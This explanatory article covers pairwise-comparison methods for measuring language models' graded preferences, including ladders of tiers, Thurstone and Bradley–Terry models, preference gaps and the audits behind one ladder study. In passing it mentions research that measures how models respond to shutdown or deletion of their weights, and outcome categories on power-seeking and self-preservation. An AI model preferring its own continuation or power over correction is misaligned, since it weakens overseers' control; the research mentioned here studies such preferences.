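# Eliciting graded preferences from language models through pairwise comparisons

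## What a graded preference curve is and where the method comes from

A graded preference curve shows how often a language model picks one statement over another as the first statement gets better in steps. Most language models will say which of two outcomes they prefer when asked. To draw the curve, a researcher writes versions of one statement at several levels of a single property and pairs each version with the same rival statement. The researcher asks the model many times which statement in each pair it prefers, then plots how often it picked the varied statement at each level.

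The following example and its counts are made up. Every level begins with the words "An eye operation leaves a blind man able to", and the levels differ only in how well he sees afterwards. The rival is always "A small town reopens its public library."

| Tier | An eye operation leaves a blind man able to… | Picks out of 20 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | tell day from night | 1 | 0.05 |
| T2 | see a hand moving in front of his face | 2 | 0.10 |
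| T3 | make out the shapes of the furniture in a room | 6 | 0.30 |
| T4 | recognise a friend's face across a table | 11 | 0.55 |
| T5 | read a book in large print | 15 | 0.75 |
| T6 | read an ordinary newspaper | 18 | 0.90 |
| T7 | read the smallest print on a medicine label | 19 | 0.95 |

The levels are called tiers, numbered from least to most preferable, and the full set is called a ladder. The library sentence is the reference statement, a fixed statement from outside the ladder that is compared with each tier. A tier's win rate is the share of trials in which the model picks it over the reference statement, and the seven win rates, in tier order, form the preference curve.

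This curve crosses one half between T3 and T4. The model usually picks the library over a man who can make out furniture, but narrowly prefers a man who can recognise a friend to the library. The curve may be flat at the top because the model places little value on the difference between reading a newspaper and reading a medicine label, or because it already picks T6 over the library so often that T7 can hardly score higher. Using a more valuable reference statement, one that T6 beats only half the time, would help to distinguish these explanations.

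Researchers use such curves, and the pairwise choices behind them, to audit a model's values. For example, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose between ways of teaching. Researchers also measure how a model trades one good against another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o's choices to calculate how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. Preferences also matter in research on AI welfare, that is, on whether things can go well or badly for an AI system itself, because many theories link welfare to the satisfaction of preferences, as *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) points out.

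### Answers, preferences and utility

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software running the model samples one. If the prompt asks for only "A" or "B", almost all the probability normally falls on those two letters. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to the letter that stands for T4 and 0.45 to the letter that stands for the library. A single trial produces one letter, which doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. In twenty trials, the model should pick T4 about eleven times, give or take two, so T4's win rate roughly approximates its probability.

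Temperature controls the draw. At 1, the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. Lower values favour the more likely letter. At 0.5, the software in effect squares the odds of 55 to 45, which raises T4's share to about 0.60, and at 0 it always takes the more likely letter. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times at temperature 1. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who introduced seven-tier ladders in *Incoherent Values?*, asked theirs twenty times at temperature 0. At temperature 0, a win rate of 0.55 no longer reflects a probability of 55 per cent, because identical prompts should return identical letters, apart from small irregularities in how providers run the models. Win rates between 0 and 1 then come mainly from swapping the order of the two options between trials.

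Decision theory, the study of rational choice, starts from a cleaner object, the preference relation. For outcomes *x* and *y*, one writes *x* ≻ *y* if an agent prefers *x*, and *x* ∼ *y* if it is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they meet two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two distinct outcomes, either *x* ≻ *y*, or *y* ≻ *x*, or *x* ∼ *y*.
- Transitivity: if *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *x* ≻ *z*.

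An agent with transitive preferences that prefers T5 to T4, and T4 to the library, must prefer T5 to the library. Failures of completeness can be harder to notice. An agent may have no preference between T4 and the library without being exactly indifferent, so that improving the man's sight from T4 to T5 still leaves it without a preference. This is called a preference gap, and an agent cannot report one if the question accepts only "A" or "B".

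When both conditions hold over a list of outcomes, we can give each outcome a number, its utility *U*, so that *U*(*x*) > *U*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≻ *y*. These numbers represent only the order of the outcomes. Utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for the seven tiers represent the same preferences as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so we can't conclude from either list that T7 is worth some multiple of T4, or that the step from T1 to T2 equals the step from T6 to T7. Win rates also record how lopsided each choice is, but converting this into distances between utilities requires an extra assumption about how choices fluctuate.

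### Why researchers force a choice

A forced choice is a question that the model must answer by picking one of two options. A researcher could instead ask the model for its opinion or have it grade each tier from 1 to 10.

Language models tend to hedge when asked for their opinions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 took neither side. Training is probably the cause. According to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, standard training methods teach models to suppress explicit value judgments, and asking them to choose between two options avoids this.

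Ratings have a different weakness, which is that a given score has to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses whole-number scores from 0 to 5 only for quick tests, because they are more prone to drift across a large set of options, and uses pairwise judgments in the deployed version. Pairwise judgments need no shared scale because each one compares only two options, but they require about thirty judgments per option, where a rating takes one.

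Studies disagree about how much the response format changes the findings. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing one of three strategies and then rating all three from 1 to 5. Every significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies had the same direction in both formats. Earlier work reviewed in *GYROval* gives more reason for concern. One team found that answers to closed survey questions move towards uniform randomness after correction for order and label effects, and another found that cultural differences grew when the closed options were removed. Two formats can also agree on the direction of a correlation without agreeing on the shape of a curve.

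A forced choice can also produce a ranking that the model would not otherwise express. In an experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant "no preference". It chose the midpoint for every pair. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries appeared. Mazeika and colleagues had found such a hierarchy with two-option questions, and they note that the same model may deny any preference between countries when asked directly.

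This could mean that the neutral option had let the model hide a preference, or that removing that option produced a ranking where the model was indifferent. We can't tell which from the midpoint experiment. A ladder helps somewhat, because arbitrary tie-breaking should be no more likely to favour a man who reads newspapers than a man who sees shapes. But a rising curve might still show only that the model recognises better outcomes, not that it cares about them.

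A forced choice records a stated preference, an answer to a direct question about what the model prefers. Economists contrast this with revealed preference, which they infer from what an agent does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes one way to compare the two in language models. The stated ranking comes from the model's choices between pairs of values, drawn from a set of 16 abstract values. The revealed ranking comes from 3,000 dilemmas, in which each action the model chooses counts as a win for the values that support it.

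### From lifted weights to ladders

Psychophysics, the part of psychology that relates physical stimuli to sensations, has used this design since before computers existed. In its method of constant stimuli, an observer compares each weight in a graded series with one standard weight and judges which is heavier. In the eye-operation ladder, the library serves as the standard weight.

The Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone applied the idea to things that no instrument can measure. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that an observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He inferred that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a most common value, and he used the share of judgments favoring each item in a pair to place the items on a scale. The law applies to a single observer who judges every pair many times and is not allowed to answer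 "equal".

Thurstone soon applied the method to moral judgments. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he gave 266 students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they had to guess. He reasoned that if 90 per cent of judges call A worse than B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A lies further from B than B lies from C. He then checked the resulting scale against the students' judgments. It implied that 83 per cent should rate seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so. The fit was looser for homicide and rape. When comparing the two directly, 56 per cent judged homicide more serious, but the scale, which draws on comparisons with all the other offences, ranked rape higher. He allowed that unreliable data might explain the reversal.

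Thurstone saw a weakness in his own argument. He had pooled one judgment per pair from each of many people and treated the result as if one person had judged each pair repeatedly. Ideally, he wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), a single observer would judge each pair several hundred times. For nineteen offences, at three hundred judgments per pair, the total is more than 50,000. No student would sit through that many, but a language model can make them without fatigue, and without remembering its earlier answers if each question starts a new conversation. Thurstone later called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, and valued the method for its formal checks of internal consistency.

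The other classic model of paired comparison is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 to rate chess players. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. It differs from Thurstone's model in the curve that links a difference in strength to a probability of winning, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted results are usually very similar. It came to be used mainly in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley's survey, *Paired Comparisons*. Developers of language models later adopted it.

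Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to language models' own preferences. They assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including a gift of a kayak, a ten per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model to the answers, and it fitted the answers of larger models better. They took a good fit as evidence of coherent values.

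Most of those outcomes are unrelated, though some of their experiments already varied a quantity in steps. In one, models chose between $1,000 now and a later sum that ranged from half to thirty times as much, which let the researchers find the sum at which the choice switched. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) had models choose between scoring points and avoiding a described pain, and raised the pain's intensity. For four of the seven models, at least one such trade-off had a threshold beyond which the model gave up points for less pain or more pleasure in most of its answers. Autenrieth later wrote each of 48 teaching principles in a version that follows it, a neutral version and a version that violates it. The three versions of each principle formed a short graded series, but he analysed all 144 texts as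 a single pool, comparing them with one another in 102,960 questions.

The seven-tier ladder came out of an objection to *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, because such functions are easy to fit, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, except in unusual cases. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, kept each original as the middle tier, T4, and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of it. After checks, 100 ladders remained. They compared every tier with the same 30 reference statements, which gave 3,000 preference curves per model.

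A ladder falls between the two problems that Thurstone distinguished. The psychophysicist knows the weights and wants to learn how finely the observer discriminates between them, whereas someone scaling offences also has to discover how serious each offence is. Whoever writes a ladder knows the order of the tiers but not the distances between them. A curve that rises unevenly is therefore not a sign of incoherence, and the primary test that Ajayi and colleagues apply checks only whether the curve ever falls. For every model they tested, at least about a fifth of the curves fell at some point.

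## What must be true for ordered levels to carry meaning

Transitivity is the reason why Ajayi and colleagues treat a falling preference curve as incoherent. If a model prefers T4 of the eye-operation ladder to the library, and each tier to the one below it, it must also prefer T5, T6 and T7 to the library. A model that instead prefers the library to T5 has preferences that run in a circle:

library ≻ T5 ≻ T4 ≻ library

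For this argument they cite *Take the sugar* (2010) by the philosopher Caspar Hare, though Hare addresses a different question. He asks how someone should choose under uncertainty when they have a preference gap between A and B, so that slightly improving A to A+ does not settle the choice. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* presents his example as a choice between two closed boxes, one larger than the other. A coin toss has put a voucher for a skiing holiday in one box and a voucher for a beach holiday in the other. You have no preference between the holidays, and an extra dollar with either one would not change that. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. Hare thinks you should take the larger box, since it offers the same chances of the same holidays plus a dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle that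 lets you take the other box, because you would not prefer the contents of the larger box however the coin landed.

The transitivity argument assumes that the model prefers A to B. Hare's paper is about an agent with no such preference, so it describes an exception to the argument.

Transitivity also applies to preferences, whereas a curve records win rates. If a win rate above one half counts as a preference, a curve that rises above one half and then drops below it violates transitivity. A drop from 0.95 to 0.90 doesn't, because the model still prefers both tiers to the reference statement. The strict test fails a curve with that drop anyway, and justifying this requires an additional assumption about noise. Psychologists have argued for decades over what counts as proof of intransitivity in people. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined the data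 from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on the subject and concluded that unambiguous evidence was lacking.

### Conditions on the ladder

Ajayi and colleagues say the curve should rise "except in unusual cases", which they tried to screen out. At least six conditions have to hold.

Each step must change only one property. If T6 in the eye-operation ladder were replaced with "work again as a night watchman", the man would see better than he did at T5, but he would also have a job, with a wage and bad hours. A model with a preference against night work could rank the new T6 below T5 without misjudging his eyesight.

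The levels must run from worse to better in an agreed direction. Ajayi and colleagues excluded, among other outcomes, a 20 per cent rise in the number of Hindus in the world over five years. One could easily write seven rates of growth for this outcome, but it isn't clear which end would be the top. A model that preferred slower growth would produce a falling curve and still be coherent. Only the model under test has to agree on the direction, and researchers can check this by having it compare the tiers with one another. In the ladder experiment, models picked the higher tier in about 97 per cent of such comparisons on average.

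Ordered levels carry meaning only if a higher level is never worse than a lower one. This condition fails only when value peaks and then declines. Levels for a pensioner who plays chess might run from ten minutes to sixteen hours a day, and most people would put the best level somewhere in the middle. Ajayi and colleagues dropped outcomes about books, films and games, citing diminishing returns on the time spent. Diminishing returns alone don't break the condition, because each increase adds less value without making the outcome worse. A hundred million dollars may be only a little better than fifty million, but few agents would prefer the fifty.

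Moving from one tier to the next must not change how the tier affects the model's judgement of the reference statement. In the eye-operation ladder, T4 is about recognising a friend and T5 is about reading a book. The library may look more valuable beside T5 than beside T4, because T5 brings reading to mind and a library serves a whole town of readers. The model might then pick T4 over the library and the library over T5. The transitivity argument depends on the library being the same option in both questions, but the model would in effect have judged it by two different standards.

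The model must be able to tell adjacent tiers apart. Suppose it is equally likely to pick reading a newspaper or reading a medicine label over a reference statement, choosing each 55 per cent of the time. In twenty independent trials of each, the higher tier will have the lower win rate about 44 per cent of the time by chance. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their ladders may contain tiers that models cannot distinguish, and that a fall in win rate between such tiers reflects an imprecise instrument.

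Finally, a higher tier must not imply bad facts that the text leaves out. This matters because the question presents the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model prefers. For example, a ladder might describe a village clinic that hires a nurse who can dress burns, then a doctor trained in burns, then a surgeon who treats only severe burns. The care improves at every step, but the higher tiers may also imply that villagers are being badly burned. Even T7 of the eye-operation ladder has this problem to a small degree, since a man who reads medicine labels may be ill.

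Using many reference statements helps separate some of these failures. If the model really prefers T5 to T6, because of the night work or the burns, T6 should do worse than T5 against most reference statements. If T6 does worse because of the link between reading and libraries, the drop should appear when the reference statement is about the library but not when it is about, say, a repaired bridge. Researchers also audit the tiers before using them, but auditing the tiers alone cannot find a problem that arises only with a particular reference statement.

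### Preference gaps

A ladder can meet all these conditions and still produce a falling curve if the model has preference gaps. Philosophers support the existence of such gaps with the small-improvement argument. In an example by Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. In general form:

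1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The last step depends on what equality means. Bales and colleagues call two things equal in value if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. If A and B were equal in this sense, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third line.

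The same argument works for preferences. That form dates back to at least 1958, when the psychologist Duncan Luce published a version he attributed to Howard Raiffa. Bales and colleagues give an example in which a flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. You have no preference. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not avalanche victims. You would rather have the counselling than not, yet it gives you no reason to save your father. They think trivial choices can work the same way. Someone with no preference between bowling and a picnic doesn't have to choose bowling just because the tram fare to the picnic has risen by ten cents.

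Some philosophers reject the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that one of Raz's careers may well be better and we can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, hold that "better than" is vague and, like "bald", has borderline cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the argument can't distinguish such vagueness from real incomparability. Ruth Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", which she takes to be a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

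Chang's case for parity uses a series much like a ladder. She compares Michelangelo with Mozart for creativity, then imagines a series of sculptors, each a little less creative than the one before, down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart corresponds to the reference statement. She reasons that a small step in one dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. It matters little for a preference curve which of these philosophers is right, because on any of their views an agent may reach a stretch of tiers for which it has no settled answer, and a forced choice makes it give one anyway.

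Suppose an agent prefers every tier of the eye-operation ladder to the tiers below it, but has a gap between the library and the three middle tiers:

| Tier | Preference | Forced pick | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | library | library | 0 |
| T2 | library | library | 0 |
| T3 | none | the man | 1 |
| T4 | none | library | 0 |
| T5 | none | the man | 1 |
| T6 | the man | the man | 1 |
| T7 | the man | the man | 1 |

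The curve falls between T3 and T4, so it fails the test. The agent chooses T3 over the library, the library over T4, and T4 over T3, but only the last choice expresses a preference, so its strict preferences contain no cycle.

Such failures will be common if gaps are wide. Suppose the agent tosses a coin once for each tier in the gap and keeps the result. A gap of *k* tiers then allows 2^*k* patterns of choices, and only *k* + 1 of them never fall. Half the curves pass when the gap covers three tiers, and fewer than one in five pass when it covers five. Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually choose consistently, with win rates near 0 or 1 rather than 0.5. This is only weak evidence against gaps, because at temperature 0 the software picks the more likely letter however small its lead.

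A different experiment might reveal the gaps. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) shows that a sequence of trades can distinguish a gap from exact indifference, although a one-shot choice cannot. Another approach is to allow a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* let models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends", left those answers out of the rankings, and reported their frequency as a sign of indeterminacy. Neutral answers would reveal more on a ladder. If a model answered "Equal" at T3, T4 and T5 but preferred T5 to T3, it couldn't mean that each is exactly as good as the library. One could then check whether the falls in its forced-choice curve occur in the same stretch.

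Gaps may lead an agent to lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes how someone with cyclic preferences can accept a series of trades, each of which they prefer to make, and end up with what they had at the start but less money. Bales and colleagues show that an agent with gaps can suffer the same loss. For example, our agent may give up the library for T3 because it has no preference between them. It then pays ten cents to improve T3 to T4 and gives up T4 for the library, which leaves it where it began but ten cents poorer. Unlike the person with cyclic preferences, it did not prefer to make two of the three trades, so it could have refused them, for instance by keeping to its earlier choices. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and argues that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing a strategy that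 is worse than another available one.

Ajayi and colleagues have a reply that holds even if such an agent is rational. They care about coherence because they want to know when to trust an agent, and they write that they cannot trust one whose choice in one situation does not indicate its choice in a related one. An observer who saw the agent in the table pick T3 over the library would wrongly expect it to pick T4 over the library too.

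This is a good reason to care about falling curves, but it shows only that the agent is hard to predict over part of the ladder, not that its values conflict. This unpredictability is also easier to fix than conflicting values. The agent could adopt a rule, such as choosing the library whenever it has no preference, and its curve would then never fall. Its preferences would still have a gap, so a curve that never falls does not show that the agent's preferences are complete.

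### When noise breaks the rule

Complete and transitive preferences can also produce a falling curve if they are noisy. In Thurstone's model, the fluctuating value that an observer places on each statement follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean μ and a spread (standard deviation) σ. The observer picks whichever statement has the higher value on that trial. If the values vary independently, the chance that a tier *T* beats a reference statement *R* is

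P(*T* beats *R*) = Φ( (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T² + σ_R²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The chance therefore depends on the spreads as well as the means. Suppose the two tiers and the reference statement have these values:

| Statement | Mean | Spread | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 1 | |
| T5 | 1 | 0.5 | Φ(1 / 1.12) = 0.81 |
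| T6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Φ(1.2 / 1.80) = 0.75 |

T6 has a higher mean than T5 and beats it about 55 per cent of the time. But T6's value varies so much that it drops below the reference statement more often than T5 does, so the curve falls by seven points even though the means are in the right order. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require T6 to beat the reference at least 81 per cent of the time.

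A language model might show this pattern if one tier's outcome is stranger or less clearly described than the next tier's, so that small changes in the prompt affect its value more. The pattern also depends on the reference statement. Against a reference with a mean of 2 and the same spread of 1, T5 wins 19 per cent of the time and T6 wins 33 per cent, because T6's wider spread now helps it beat a reference with a higher mean. The win rate falls from T5 to T6 only if the reference's mean is below about 0.67. In this model, a tier with a higher mean than the reference always wins more than half the time, so unequal spreads cannot push its true win rate below one half.

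Several assumptions about noise do guarantee that the curve never falls, as long as the mean values rise from tier to tier:

- All tiers have the same spread in Thurstone's model. The reference statement may have a different one.
- The Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds of a win, which are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, then equal the tier's score minus the reference's score. More generally, it is enough that the chance of a win always increases with the difference between the scores.
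- The model draws a complete ranking of all the statements on each trial, and every ranking it might draw keeps the tiers in order.

The last of these allows a lot of variation. A model might judge by the number of people helped on one trial and by the depth of the benefit on another, which could move the library up or down several places. As long as both standards rank better sight above worse sight, each gives a curve that never falls, and so does any mixture of the two. This possibility matters because, as its title states, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than a single one.

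Direct comparisons between tiers limit the size of the fall in win rate that noise can explain. Suppose T5, T6 and the reference statement each have some value on any given trial, and the model always picks the higher of the two it sees. If T5 is above the reference on that trial and T6 is below it, T5 must be above T6. The true win rate against the reference therefore cannot fall from T5 to T6 by more than the chance that T5 beats T6 directly. In the example that chance is 45 per cent, so a fall of seven points is well within the limit.

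Noise can explain much less in the ladder experiment, where models picked the lower tier in only about 3 per cent of direct comparisons. Even if all those errors involved neighbouring tiers, models would get such pairs wrong only about one time in ten on average. Noise at that rate could still produce many small falls, each enough to fail the strict test, but it could not produce a fall of thirty points for a typical pair of neighbours, apart from chance variation in a limited number of trials. A fall that large would suggest that a tier's value changes with the statement beside it, as in the example of reading and libraries.

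### Order without equal steps

Ajayi and colleagues used a language model to write their ladders. They told it to make each tier "meaningfully different from adjacent tiers" but did not ask for equal steps, so the tier numbers show only the tiers' order.

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains the standard distinctions between scales. An ordinal scale only ranks things, like a list of priorities. An interval scale also has a unit, so it can measure differences. On the Fahrenheit scale, boiling water is 180 degrees hotter than ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero does not mean an absence of heat. A ratio scale also has a meaningful zero, so we can say that a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Chang stresses that things can be ranked even when no common unit measures the difference between them.

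Tiers form an ordinal scale. That is enough for a test of whether the curve falls, because stretching or squeezing the distances between tiers would not change the result. Ajayi and colleagues also fit a regression with a stronger assumption, that each step up the ladder adds the same amount, β, to the log-odds of picking the tier. A positive β indicates that the model tends to favour higher tiers, and they use it that way. The size of β is harder to interpret because it averages over steps of unknown and possibly very different lengths. If one ladder has twice the slope of another, the model may care more about the first ladder's property, or its writer may have taken bigger steps.

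Win rates can supply a unit if one accepts a model of the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the invented win rates for the eye-operation ladder give these scores, with the library at zero:

| Tier | Win rate | Score (log-odds) | Step from the tier below |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.05 | −2.94 | |
| T2 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.75 |
| T3 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.35 |
| T4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| T5 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
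| T6 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| T7 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.75 |

The steps between levels are unequal, and they don't match the steps in win rate. Going from T3 to T4 adds 25 percentage points and going from T5 to T6 adds only 15, yet the second step is slightly larger in log-odds. The scores form an interval scale only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Even then, scores of 2.20 for T6 and 1.10 for T5 don't mean that the language model values T6 twice as much, because the zero is just the position of the library. Measured from a reference statement that scores 0.5 on this scale, T6 would score 1.70 and T5 would score 0.60, making T6 nearly three times as high.

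## Writing the levels and checking them

A falling curve counts against a model only if its ladder is sound, so it matters who writes and checks the tiers. Ajayi and colleagues built 100 ladders from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, which they count as 510 in 30 categories.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in *Utility Engineering* | | 510 |
| Drop eight categories | 149 | 361 |
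| Drop ten more categories | 180 | 181 |
| Drop single outcomes | 35 | 146 |
| Audit the ladders | 46 | 100 |

### Choosing the statements

The first cut removed whole categories that lack a usable scale. Besides books, films and games, it removed jobs and work activities, because people disagree about what makes one job better than another. It also removed legal rights for AI systems, because a right is usually either granted or not, and popular culture and sports, because their outcomes have no property that one could strengthen or weaken.

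Three of the categories in the second cut, including power-seeking and self-preservation, already had graded versions. The 92 outcomes in some other categories could increase only in amount.

Ajayi and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, look for a property in each remaining outcome that determines how choice-worthy it is. They dropped 35 outcomes. Nineteen differ only in an amount, and 17 of those are gifts of money, from $1 to $100 million. Eight describe a policy or event that either happens or doesn't, such as the abolition of the US Electoral College. Four have no agreed better direction, such as "AI companions become more popular than dating apps for finding romantic connections." The last four, including term limits for members of Congress, were dropped because requests to the model failed, though retrying might have fixed this.

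Some of these decisions are debatable. A Washington State wealth tax on people with over $100 million counts as a yes-or-no policy, though one could easily make a ladder by varying the rate or the threshold. But the levels would then differ only in an amount, and people would disagree about which end was the top.

### Writing the tiers

Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote three worse and three better versions of each original statement. It had instructions to change only the chosen property, and to vary quality or magnitude rather than the number of items. For example, it could replace a poor generator with an excellent one, but not one generator with five.

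For properties where more is worse, such as debt or the depth of a recession, a second set of instructions reversed the scale, so that T1 is the deepest recession and T7 the mildest. A higher tier is therefore always meant to be better, and the same test works for every ladder.

People then read the ladders and flagged 35 for revision (the match with the 35 dropped outcomes is a coincidence). Some changed several properties at once. Others used stronger adjectives instead of changing the situation, or had a T4 that wasn't the original statement. The team rewrote the flagged ladders by hand with help from a language model.

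### Three audits

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged all 146 ladders in three separate audits.

The first audit checked the order of each ladder's tiers by comparing them in pairs. The judge saw each of the 21 pairs in both orders and chose the outcome it preferred. A ladder stayed if at least 95 per cent of the 42 answers favoured the higher tier, which allows two mistakes. This left 123 ladders.

The second check was for steps that change something besides the stated property. The judge assessed each of the six steps between neighbouring tiers ten times. Each time, it wrote the strongest case that the step was clean and the strongest case that it was suspect, then gave a verdict.

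Ajayi and colleagues judged each step with a binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as the step's ten verdicts. A step was clean if it had at least eight clean verdicts and this probability was no more than 5 per cent. In practice it needed nine, because a fair coin lands heads eight or more times in ten about 5.5 per cent of the time. A step was a "major suspect" only if the probability was at most 0.1 per cent, which took all ten verdicts. A ladder passed if all six steps were clean, failed if at least four were major suspects, and was otherwise inconclusive. Nine ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. Only the failed ladders were dropped, which left 124.

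In the third audit, the judge saw all seven tiers at once, shuffled and labelled A to G, and ranked them from least to most preferable. Only the 109 ladders whose exact order it recovered were kept. Most of the 37 failed ladders were ranked in nearly the right order. The average rank correlation across all 146 ladders (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match) was 0.973, which implies about 41 reversed pairs in total, or little more than one per failed ladder.

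Exactly 100 ladders passed all three audits. The first two audits had already reduced the set to 104, so the ranking removed only four more. The paper also reports that 119 ladders passed both the ranking and each of the other audits, which must be a mistake, because only 109 passed the ranking.

### How far to trust the audits

The property audit is the weakest of the three. Only nine ladders passed it outright, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. Its rule can also keep a ladder that the judge marked suspect in nearly every verdict. For example, if three of a ladder's six steps each get ten suspect verdicts out of ten and the other three get nine, 57 of the 60 verdicts are suspect, but the ladder stays because only three steps count as major suspects.

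Ajayi and colleagues reply that requiring six statistically clean steps would be too conservative with ten trials each, and that they wanted strong evidence of a fault before dropping a ladder. They are right that the pass mark is severe. If the judge had a 90 per cent chance of calling each step of a good ladder clean in any one trial, that ladder would pass only about 16 per cent of the time. More trials would have helped at little cost, since the audits took about $79 of the roughly $2,750 spent on the experiment. They could also have scored each ladder by its share of clean verdicts. If curves fell just as often on the cleanest ladders, mixed steps could not be the main cause of the falls.

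The better evidence for the tier order is that the models under test nearly always picked the higher tier in direct comparisons. A falling curve therefore conflicts with the model's own preferences, regardless of the judge's verdict, even if a step mixes two properties, as the night watchman's T6 does. A mixed step would still make it harder to say that the curve measures the value of sight, and the model could weigh the added features differently depending on the reference statement.

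The defence applies better to some models than others. When allowed to reason before answering, GPT-5.4 ordered every pair correctly on 85 of the 100 ladders. The small model Ministral-3B did so on only 12.

The judge is also a language model. People edited the ladders, but Ajayi and colleagues collected no data from human subjects, so they did not measure whether people would put the tiers in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and was also tested on them, and GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as the GPT-5.4 models, which account for six of the 16 configurations tested. Related models may share biases, such as treating the more emphatic sentence as the better outcome. Ajayi and colleagues suggest a preregistered study of whether people and language models agree that neighbouring tiers are distinct.

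Finally, the set covers topics unevenly, with 29 ladders on US politics, 15 on personal finances and 11 on human well-being, but only three on personal freedom and one on religion. US politics therefore counts 29 times as much as religion in a model's overall score. Ajayi and colleagues also report results by category, and argue that differences between categories may come from the models rather than the difficulty of the task, because all ladders have the same structure. But ladders with the same number of tiers can still have steps of different sizes, and some may be better constructed than others. Because religion has only one ladder, we can't tell whether its result reflects the topic or the wording of that ladder's seven sentences.

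### Numbers, words and quantities

Researchers have also graded concepts without writing a full description of each level. The eye operation could use any of these scales:

| Kind of level | A low level | A high level |
|---|---|---|
| Description | able to make out the shapes of the furniture in a room | able to read an ordinary newspaper |
| Number | sight of 3, where 0 is blindness and 10 is perfect sight | sight of 8 on the same scale |
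| Intensity word | slightly better sight | dramatically better sight |
| Quantity | able to read letters 40 mm tall at arm's length | able to read letters 2 mm tall at arm's length |

Keeling and colleagues borrowed their scale from hospitals, where patients rate pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). The order of the levels is indisputable, and the scale fits almost any concept. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used it in *Beyond Mimicry* for threats to an AI system, including shutdown and the deletion of its weights, the numbers set by training that define the model.

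However, a model can respond to rising digits without considering what they measure, so a smooth curve doesn't guarantee that the scale made sense. In *Beyond Mimicry*, the prompt about restricting a model's capabilities defined 0 as "no shutdown time" and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently because of a copying error. Mikaelson and colleagues placed only one of the 48 combinations of model and threat or reward in their top class, for a large and smooth response, and it came from this prompt.

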